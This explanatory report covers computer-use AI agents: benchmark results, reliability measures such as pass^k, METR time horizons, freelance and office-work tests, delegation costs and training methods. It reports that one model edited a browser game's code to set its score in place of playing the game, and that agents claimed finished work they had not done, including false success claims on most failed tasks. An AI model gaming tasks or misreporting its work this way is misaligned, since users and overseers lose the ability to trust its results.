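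Shortcuts may be easier in this test than elsewhere, because its imitation websites share a framework with a standard address for reading and changing a site's stored data. A real bank or shop wouldn't normally let a visitor change its records this way. In a task where the agent had to play a browser game, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the game's code for this kind of access and tried to set its score to 150. The purpose of the task was to play the game, so this shortcut can't be defended as a more efficient way to do it.

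Both readings are partly true, and the balance may be changing. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate elements in detailed screenshots of professional software, Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9%. An agent that can locate buttons this well has less need to avoid them, so when it uses code instead, it is more likely to be doing so by choice. But ScreenSpot-Pro uses still images, so it doesn't show whether Astra could catch the moving pop-up.

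### Is computer use solved?

In September 2026, Leon Furze, who writes about AI in education, published a blog post titled "Computer Using AI is Solved". Two months earlier, Steelman Labs had published the opposite claim. The disagreement depends partly on whether "computer use" means operating the software or completing the work.

*Claude Computer Use* (Furze, 2024) describes an agent that operated a website successfully but did the assignment badly. Furze built a mock course website and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do an assignment there. In about 2 minutes and 40 seconds, Claude loaded the site, found the subject, opened the assignment and wrote a response, which Furze called terrible.

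OpenAI's claims for Astra are the strongest evidence that the problem is close to solved. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra handles spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed", and describes the video demonstration as seamless but staged. Benchmark results support the claim about speed. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, against 75 minutes for Sol and a median of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person. However, Astra's average includes tasks it didn't complete, while the human figure is for completed tasks.

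Steelman Labs bases its case on the June results, especially the binary score of 20.6%, and on a best score of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam. Both figures predate Astra, which scored more than twice as high on Agents' Last Exam. Agents' Last Exam is also weaker evidence about interfaces than OSWorld 2.0, because only 34% of its public tasks use graphical software as the main tool.

Steelman Labs also has a commercial interest in its conclusion, because it is developing an alternative in which one model plans and a second, faster model controls the mouse and reacts to changes on the screen. It calls larger models and more tokens a dead end. The gains since July count against that prediction, since Astra and Claude Opus 5 are general models and improved a great deal.

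Steelman Labs's more specific criticism, that an agent working from separate screenshots reacts too slowly, is better supported. Yuan and colleagues describe the same weakness, but only six of their 108 tasks involve a screen that changes between looking and acting, so slow reactions can't explain most of the failures. Steelman Labs also cites the breakdown of effort as evidence that most computation goes into seeing and clicking. But the breakdown counts five-step windows, not computation, and reasoning about tools has the second-largest share.

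Agents now score around 86% on short tasks in common desktop programs, so it is fair to call those tasks "solved", but it is too early to say the same of work that takes a person an hour or more. Astra's 72.6% means it missed more than a quarter of the weighted checkpoints, and a user isn't told which ones. Someone would still have to check the expense claim against the receipts before sending it, and on paid work the client may reject the whole result over one serious mistake.

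## The same task run many times: how reliable agents are

An agent that files an expense claim correctly once may get the same claim wrong the next time, even with the same model and files. Most benchmark scores don't show this, because they come from a single run of each task or an average over several. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues ran GPT-5, in a harness called Agent S3, ten times each on tasks from OSWorld. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. It solved roughly 42% on some runs but not others, and never solved the remaining 22%.

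### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Researchers describe such results with three measures, each averaged over all the tasks in a test. pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For the agent above, pass@10 was about 78% and pass^10 about 36%.

Researchers can estimate pass^k and pass@k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs of a task, 35 of the 120 ways to pick three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. Only one of the 120 contains only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. In general, with c successes in n runs, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n.

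Suppose two agents both have an average success rate of 70%. The first has a 70% chance of success each time it runs any task. Over five runs of a task, its chance of succeeding every time is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and its chance of succeeding at least once is 99.8%. The second always solves the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest, so both figures, averaged across tasks, are 70%.

The first agent nearly always succeeds eventually if it can keep trying. This is fine for drawing a chart, where the user can look at each version and keep the good one. It's much less useful for buying a train ticket, because a failed attempt may already have bought the wrong one. The user also can't leave the agent to do the same job every week, because it will fail in about three weeks out of ten.

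The second agent is easier to work with once the user knows which tasks it can do, and one trial of each task is enough to find out. The user can then give it the tasks it completed and skip the others, since retrying them will never help.

For an average success rate of p, pass^k must lie between pᵏ, the first agent's pattern, and p, the second's. GPT-5 averaged 57.6% in the study's main experiments, so its pass^3 could have been between 19% and 57.6%, and it was 45.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 70.2%, so its pass^3 could have been between 35% and 70.2%, and it was 61.2%. Both results are closer to the second pattern, though a user would still find many tasks that the agents complete only some of the time.

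These models are old, and the best agents now score about 86% on the repaired version of OSWorld. Judging from that average alone, their pass^10 could be anywhere between 22% and 86%.

### Why the runs differ

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked at three possible causes: randomness, ambiguous instructions, and changes of plan between runs. They ran each of 361 OSWorld tasks three times in every setting. They used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi 2.5 in most of the experiments, and three smaller models, which they could control more closely, in the experiments on randomness.

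A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so an obvious remedy is to make it always pick the most likely one. When models ran this way and their output no longer depended on the other requests on the server, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Every model still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others, presumably because the computer doesn't behave the same way each time. Giving the model one fixed plan, written before the first run, didn't reliably help either.

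The researchers then changed the time zone and the look of the desktop, including the wallpaper, cursor size, icons and dock position. None of these changes should affect how to do the tasks, but Claude's pass^3 fell by 5.5 points, a statistically significant drop. GPT-5's fell by 3.8 points, which could be due to chance, and Kimi's barely changed.

Ambiguity had a larger effect. In two examples, the instruction had two reasonable readings. Asked to "Make Times New Roman the default Font", GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the scoring script checked for a change for all future documents. Asked to add a "note" to a slide, Kimi added a comment, but the script checked for speaker notes.

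To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite each instruction to state what the script would check, then corrected by hand 25 rewrites that had made the task impossible or trivial. In a separate experiment, they kept the original wording and allowed up to five retries. Before each retry, the agent learned only that it had failed, or a simulated user told it what was wrong. The table gives pass^3 in each case and the results of an experiment on planning.

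| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Changed desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified, with a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
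| Clarified, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Specific feedback helped every model, Kimi the most. GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better with one attempt at a clear instruction than with repeated attempts at a vague one.

I would expect smaller gains in ordinary use, however, because some of the "ambiguity" was a fault in the test.

One task asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the script accepted only three. The agent failed all three runs with that instruction, then succeeded in all three when the rewritten instruction asked for three addresses. In another case, the simulated user named the exact configuration key to change, which few real users could do.

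Clarifying the instructions also raised pass@1, by 10.5 points for GPT-5, so much of the benefit came from solving more tasks rather than solving the same ones more consistently. For Kimi, the gap between pass@1 and pass^3 widened from 15.1 to 17.3 points.

The planning experiment started from the clarified instructions. A model compared several earlier runs of the same task, with the correct scores attached, and wrote a plan for the next runs based on what had worked. This helped GPT-5 and Kimi but made Claude perform worse. The researchers suspect this is because Claude prefers to use code, which makes changes that don't appear in screenshots, so the comparison missed them. The method would suit a recurring task such as a weekly report, but it can't help with a task the agent has never tried, and somebody has to supply the correct scores.

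### How errors add up over a long task

Even rare errors matter when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the task needs all n of them, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. With 99% success per step, an agent would finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 actions per task on OSWorld 2.0. At that length, 99% success per step would give about a 4% chance of finishing, and an agent would need about 99.8% per step to finish half the time.

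Real agents don't follow this formula, partly because they can notice a mistake and undo it. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 90%. If it repairs only half of its errors, the chance is about 61%. This is why taking a screenshot after each step can be worthwhile. But the agents in OSWorld 2.0 often noticed a problem and carried on with the same plan, and some mistakes, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

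Errors also come in groups. When GPT-5 changed the wrong font setting, the task failed because of one misunderstanding at the start, even though every click may have been correct.

An agent can succeed more often than the formula predicts if its errors are grouped in a few runs. An agent that does 100 runs of 100 steps each and gets 1% of the steps wrong makes 100 errors. If those errors fall at random, about 37 runs will contain none. But if they come from five misunderstandings that each spoil 20 steps of a different run, the other 95 runs succeed. A developer therefore can't work out the success rate from the error rate per step alone.

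A failure may also appear long after its cause. Chen and colleagues trace some failures to problems that existed before the run began, such as gaps in the training data or overly broad permissions.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how an agent's success rate changes with task length, defined as the time a skilled person needs. The agent is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that estimates the chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the estimated chance of success is 50%.

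The curve gives the probability of success as P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A user who demands a higher success rate therefore has to accept shorter tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. Those two figures imply a b of about 0.8, at which 90% success would correspond to tasks of about nine minutes and 99% to about half a minute.

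The last number is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A 50% horizon is ambiguous in the same way as the 70% average of the two agents above. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

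METR also doesn't count separate small jobs as one long task. Entering 1,000 unrelated invoices might take a person two days, but METR treats it as a short task done 1,000 times. An agent with a horizon of many hours could still succeed on only 99% of the invoices and get ten wrong.

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In 2025, METR extended the method to other kinds of work and found similar exponential growth, but the horizons differed in length. The horizon for computer use was much shorter than the one for software. That result is outdated because it predates the large gains on OSWorld, but it is still a good reason not to apply a software horizon to work in a browser.

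### METR's November 2026 update

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It added tasks that take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. METR had called any measurement above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons in the original plot doubled every four months, and growth on tasks with checkable answers is still exponential. The tasks are again largely software tasks.

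The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR has also had few long tasks, which adds to the uncertainty. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

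Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In METR's update, the models did less well on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had improved at designing them from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

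Results from real work are lower too. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff give them. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

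Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that charts like METR's greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. At 80% success, he puts horizons extrapolated from benchmarks at 33 times the one OpenAI observed internally, which his figures imply was only about 12 minutes. The exact size of the gap is doubtful because the benchmark figure is an estimate derived from a general capability score, not a METR measurement. Some of the tasks that employees delegate may also be impossible, whereas people have completed most of METR's.

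But if the 12-minute figure is roughly right, it matters more to most users than a horizon of many hours on METR's tasks. An agent that finishes nearly half of its three-hour tasks would still fail one in five of the tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

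## The Remote Labor Index: agents on paid freelance projects

Freelance work is a good test of whether an agent can finish a job, because a client who orders a logo or a floor plan either accepts the result or sends it back. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, built by a team from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects in which human judges consider its work at least as good as a professional's. The highest rate was 2.5% in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026.

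### Where the projects came from

The researchers advertised on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and recruited 358 people who had done an average of 89 jobs there. The freelancers sold them samples of past work, with the instructions and files, for an average of $41 per project. The researchers rejected more than half of the 550 projects they bought and added a few dozen from other sources.

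The finished set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture are among the most common. The set also includes some data analysis, translation and contract work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633. The freelancers reported these times and prices themselves.

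An automation rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelance work, because the index excludes some kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do much of it, which lowers the rate. They also left out work that requires a team or conversations with the client, such as project management and tutoring. Agents would probably have done badly at those, so excluding them probably raises the rate.

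### How people judge the work

The agent receives a brief and a folder of input files. The brief describes the job, lists the supplied material and specifies which files to deliver. The agent also gets a list of file formats that the judges can open, but it never sees the professional's version. In the original tests, the agent was instructed not to ask questions.

The judges study the brief and the professional's version, then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. Each judge gives one overall verdict, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues found detailed checklists inadequate because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. If the professional's version has a small flaw, the judges excuse a similar one in the agent's.

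The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because nearly all the work fails. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are more convincing. They reviewed every success, and two of them rejudged a random sample of 50 projects and found no work that the judges had wrongly rejected.

### The first results

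| Agent | Automation rate | Value of completed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 |

ChatGPT agent's 1.3% is about three projects, worth a total of $520 out of $143,991 for the whole set. Manus, a commercial agent that also had its own virtual computer, completed about six.

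The agents succeeded so rarely that their ranking by success rate means little. The judges also compared the agents' work in pairs to decide which version came closer to finishing the job. ChatGPT agent came third on that measure, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

GPT-5 did better with a command line (1.7%) than with a harness that also let it use the screen and mouse (0.8%). The difference is only about two projects (four against two), but it is consistent with GPT-5.5's later tendency to use code on OSWorld 2.0.

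### What went wrong, and what worked

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems in roughly 400 evaluations into four categories. One piece of work could have several.

| Problem | Share of the agents' work |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Damaged, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some failures were obvious. One agent delivered a video of about 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes, and in another project a house looked different from one view to the next.

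A single brief can require a lot of work. For one project, to redesign a flat, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs of the bathroom and some measurements. The designer had to produce three bathroom designs with several images of each, six furniture layouts, and detailed plans for the lighting, electrical outlets and floors. These files all have to describe the same rooms, so one misplaced wall in the floor plan can make the others wrong.

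The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how newer models handled this project in 2026. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but made it with an image generator. The 3D model it should have been rendered from had no textures and was badly misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work, then found the 3D model useless for viewing the room from another angle.

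The early successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and code. Agents separated vocals from accompaniment, joined a voice-over to its opening and closing music, and made sound effects for a retro video game. Manus produced acceptable Halloween advertisements for a recipe business, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 built an interactive web chart.

Agents can do much of this work by writing code or calling an image generator, and the result is often a single file. They had more trouble in fields such as architecture and game development, where checking the work meant looking at it from several sides or trying it out. A game may be unpleasant to play even if its code runs without errors.

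### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The Center for AI Safety published the middle group of scores below in mid-2026. The last four come from a table on Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, the model it released in November.

| Model or agent | Published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | October 2025 | 1.3% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% |
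| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Fable 5.2's score corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects, more than twice Fable 5.1's score. Fable 5.2 still falls short on most projects.

Better models account for only part of the rise since 2025. In the first tests, the computer-use harness stopped after an hour by default, and an average attempt cost $2.34. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. It also supplied more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would. The first agent revised its work until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. The center says this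 loop improved results, but it hasn't published by how much.

Skill with a computer explains little of the gap between the newest models on freelance projects. On the latest version of OSWorld, Anthropic reports partial scores of 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Opus 5.5 and 79.5% for Astra. Opus 5.5 scores close to Fable 5.2 but completes only half as many freelance projects, about the same number as Astra. One likely reason is that partial scores give credit for unfinished work. Freelance projects also require visual taste, which matters much less in tasks such as filing an expense claim.

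Project length doesn't predict success either. In the mid-2026 results, the success rate stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer, whereas METR's time horizon assumes that it falls. Models quickly finished some digital art and coding that takes people hours, but couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

### AutomationBench: office work without a screen

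*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests more routine work. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, a company that connects business applications, and they used AI models to write tasks based on jobs that Zapier's customers had found hard to automate. The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, customer support, finance and human resources. The agent works through the APIs of 47 simulated applications rather than a screen, and has to search for the functions it needs.

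In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to find the company's priority rules in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled, and post a summary in Slack with both meeting IDs. It may also need to check the inbox for an email that overrides the rules. A program then inspects the final records and gives no credit for a partly finished task. It also checks for unwanted actions, such as messaging everyone in the company.

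In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. The models had little trouble with the APIs. Even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97% on simple tasks with explicit instructions. On the real tasks, the models stopped searching too early, assumed that customer records were in the usual database when they were in a spreadsheet, or processed only some of the emails in a list and reported that they had finished.

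OpenAI reported a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench for GPT-6 Astra in September, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, Anthropic's table had Gemini 4 Carbon first with 53.9% and Fable 5.2 second with 51.4%. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by only ten points on this test, although it completes twice as many freelance projects. A company that wants an agent to update its customer records would learn more from AutomationBench than from the Remote Labor Index.

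Neither test lets the agent ask the client a question. AutomationBench gives the agent one instruction and no further contact, so stopping to ask whether an old policy still applies can only hurt its score. The two tests therefore can't measure an improvement OpenAI reports in Astra, which it says has become better at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. OpenAI also says that in Codex, Astra can keep working on other parts of the task while it waits for an answer.

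They also leave out revision by the client. A freelancer often sends a draft, hears that the logo should be larger and fixes it in ten minutes, but in the Remote Labor Index the same flaw could make the whole project count as a failure. The clear, self-contained briefs, on the other hand, make agents look more capable than they would in ordinary freelance work, because part of a designer's job is finding out what the client wants before anyone has written a brief. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but argue that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions.

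### Healthcare: performance, safety and cost

Healthcare staff often copy information between programs that don't share data. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) gives the example of a clinician recommending an MRI scan, which the insurer must approve. The information the insurer needs is already in the patient's record, but someone has to find it and type it into the insurer's website. OpenAI wants agents to do this, and on 16 November it published results for their performance, safety and cost in clinical and administrative work.

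It makes sense to measure completion, errors and cost separately. An agent could complete the request but also attach another patient's record, and a test of completion alone might miss that error. A very careful agent could avoid such errors but cost more than the employee it was meant to help.

The headline of *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) mentions 99% on clinical safety benchmarks. This figure may describe answers to clinical questions, since the headline lists it separately from the agents and OpenAI announced better answers to such questions on the same day. Readers could easily mistake it for the agents' success rate, but answering a question safely is a different skill from entering the right code in an insurer's form.

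There is little independent evidence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built MedCUA-Bench, a test with 18 clinical scenarios, write that the reliability of agents in medical software is largely unvalidated. Medical programs look quite different from ordinary office software and require specialist knowledge, and researchers have few public copies to test on. An agent's OSWorld score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would handle a hospital's record system.

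OpenAI is developing the agents with the healthcare companies CVS Health, Cigna, Abridge and Ambience. *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (OpenAI, 2026) describes similar work on contracts. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) lists referrals and insurers' approvals among the first uses. Organisations can require approval for the agents' actions and log them. The log helps staff trace a wrong entry, but the organisation still has to assign someone to notice and correct mistakes. Otherwise, the patient may be the first to discover a mistake, for example when an expected scan doesn't happen.

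### When delegation pays

Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a freelancer only if the agent's work is unusable. The client always pays for the agent (A) and for the time spent checking its work (K), but saves the freelancer's fee (H) if the work is usable, which has probability p. Trying the agent first saves money on average when p is greater than (A + K) / H.

In 2025, having ChatGPT agent attempt every project to find the few it could complete would have lost money. At an average of $2.34 per attempt, all 240 projects would have cost about $560, while the successful ones were worth $520. The judges took 11.4 minutes on average to assess a piece of work, so one person would also have needed about 46 hours to find the three successes.

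The calculation for 2026 depends on project size. The table uses the Center for AI Safety's spending limits and assumes that the client's time is worth $60 an hour. At the judges' average of 11.4 minutes per check, each check costs $11.40.

| Freelancer's fee | Cost of the agent | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (median) | $50 | 31% |
| $200 (median) | $150 | 81% |
| $633 (average) | $50 | 10% |
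| $633 (average) | $150 | 26% |

Fable 5.2, with a success rate of 41.3%, would save money on the median project at $50 per attempt but not at $150. Astra, at 20.8%, would lose money on the median project even at $50, but would save money on a $633 project at that price. These amounts are spending limits, so many attempts will cost less. Larger projects look attractive because success didn't fall with project length in mid-2026. But success can vary widely between fields, so a client who knows that agents are good at audio editing and bad at floor plans can do much better than the averages suggest.

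Mazeika and colleagues use their own measure of savings, autoflation, which is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls when each one goes to the cheapest agent or person able to complete it. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work. Autoflation therefore shows what a client could save by knowing in advance which projects the agent will complete, and real clients will save less.

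A client is also likely to need more than 11.4 minutes to check the work. The judges could compare it with a professional's finished version, which a client doesn't have, and could stop as soon as they found a serious flaw. Mazeika and colleagues expect checking to take longer as agents' work improves and its flaws become harder to find. The time also depends on the job. Anyone can check a short voice-over by listening to it, but to catch the problem with GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, the client had to open the 3D model and know what to look for.

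Having another AI model check the work doesn't yet solve this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, but it accepted far too much of the newer models' work. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a developer could use it to compare two versions of an agent, but a client couldn't rely on it to approve a piece of work such as a floor plan.

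The agent's own report of whether it succeeded is even less useful. In the April results from AutomationBench, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed success on 72% of the tasks it failed. Even if it also reported every real success, only about one in eight of its success reports was true. Newer models complete far more of these tasks, which alone makes their success reports more likely to be true, but someone still has to check the work.

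Mistakes that the client misses when checking the work can cost more than everything else. In the favourable case of a $200 project, a $50 agent and a 41.3% success rate, the client saves about $21 per project on average. If the client misses one in twenty of the unacceptable results, and each costs $1,000, the saving is gone. A flawed advertisement will rarely do that much damage, but a floor plan with a misplaced wall easily could once a builder has started work.

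## How agents are trained to use computers

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working with Ironclad to train and test its models on contract work. Companies use Ironclad's software to draft, approve, sign and store contracts. To train an agent for such work, a developer needs realistic tasks, software the agent can practise in, and a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded.

### Contract work with Ironclad

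Ironclad is the first of a small number of software companies that OpenAI is working with directly. These companies know how customers use their products, so they can help pick tasks that are difficult and valuable. OpenAI and each partner then turn the tasks into problems for training and evaluating models. OpenAI wants the models to learn a company's business rules, carry out multi-step workflows, and check their own work against the original request.

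An agent can click accurately and still fail a task because it doesn't follow the company's rules. For example, a sales manager might ask an agent to prepare a contract with a new customer for £60,000, payable in 90 days. The company's policy requires the finance director's approval above £50,000 and forbids payment terms longer than 60 days. The agent has to find the right template, fill in the customer's details, notice that the payment terms break the policy, and ask the manager what to do. It then has to send the contract to the finance director rather than the usual approver.

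A scoring program can easily check that the price field contains 60,000 and that the contract went to the finance director, much as the programs in OSWorld 2.0 check an expense claim. But a developer would probably need a lawyer or another model to judge whether a reworded liability clause still protects the company.

OpenAI and Ironclad have close ties. In June 2026, LawNext's *Ironclad Founder Jason Boehmig Joins OpenAI to Develop Products* (2026) reported that Boehmig, a co-founder and former chief executive of Ironclad, would lead OpenAI's development of products for the legal industry. He remained Ironclad's executive chairman. Ironclad also lists OpenAI among the companies that trust its platform. Both companies benefit if agents look good at contract work, so their joint results deserve the same caution as OpenAI's internal tests.

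Before it announced the partnership, OpenAI had already said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model had received targeted training for professional environments. The launch demonstrations included formatting a legal document. OpenAI is also developing healthcare agents for discharge planning and for contact with patients between visits.

### Learning from demonstrations

In imitation learning, people record themselves doing tasks on a computer, and the model learns to predict what they did. Each step of a recording pairs what was on the screen with the person's next action. For a demonstration of T steps, training adjusts the model's internal numbers, written θ, to maximise this sum:

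log π_θ(a₁ | h₁, o₁, g) + … + log π_θ(a_T | h_T, o_T, g)

Here a is the action the person took, o is the observation, h is the agent's record of earlier steps, and g is the user's goal. If the person clicked the search box and the model gave that click a probability of 60%, training raises that probability. The logarithm makes the penalty severe when the model gives the demonstrated action a probability near zero. An action at 60% contributes about −0.5 to the sum, and one at 1% contributes about −4.6.

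The sum rewards the agent for matching the person's actions, which is slightly different from rewarding it for completing the task. For example, Ctrl+S and the File menu both save a file, but if the person used the menu, training makes the agent more likely to use the menu and less likely to use the shortcut.

A more serious problem is that demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. The people who record them are usually competent, so they rarely open the wrong menu and have to close it. When the agent works by itself, one small mistake can therefore take it to a screen unlike any in its training. It is more likely to make another mistake there, which takes it further from what it was trained on. Researchers call this difference between training and use a distribution shift, and here the agent's own mistakes cause it.

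In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how much this can hurt an agent's performance. They assumed that each step of a task carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and that the agent departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator would meet. Over T steps, the agent's expected total penalty can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε.

The square comes from adding up the steps after a mistake. If an agent with an error rate of ε gets back on course immediately after each mistake, it spends an expected Tε steps off course in a task of T steps. If it never gets back, it is off course for every remaining step as well, so a longer task gives it both more chances to go wrong and more steps to spend off course afterwards.

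| Steps in the task | Gets back on course at once | Never gets back | Ross and Bagnell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.97 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 7.23 | 16.0 |

Each time the task doubles in length, the cost doubles for the agent that recovers and nearly quadruples for the one that doesn't.

This is a worst case, and mistakes on a computer can often be reversed. A browser has a back button, and most programs can undo an edit. Developers can also record demonstrations that start from a mistake. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a more systematic remedy, in which the learner acts, an expert says what to do in the situations it reaches, and the learner is then trained on those answers too. For computer use this would be a lot of work, because someone would have to go through the agent's failed attempts screen by screen.

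### Learning from attempts

Reinforcement learning lets the agent practise in situations that its own mistakes create, and it doesn't need an expert to label each step. The agent attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. Training aims to maximise the expected reward, E[R(τ)], where τ is the agent's trajectory in one attempt and R(τ) is its score.

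If an agent tries to book the same flight eight times and succeeds twice, a common method scores each success 1 and each failure 0, then compares each score with the average of 0.25. Training then makes the actions in the two successes more likely, including any wasted clicks, and the actions in the six failures less likely. Over thousands of tasks, wasted clicks should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects mostly cancel out. If an agent opened the wrong page, went back and still booked the flight, training reinforces the recovery too.

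Every attempt at a task has to start from the same conditions. If the first attempt books the last seat on a flight, the others can't be compared with it. Developers therefore use resettable environments, which are virtual machines or imitation websites that return to a saved state after each attempt. Real websites are hard to reset, and they caused other problems for ChatGPT agent. Chu told Sequoia Capital that training ran on perhaps thousands of virtual machines, that websites went down and that the team kept running into capacity limits. He called this a major limitation.

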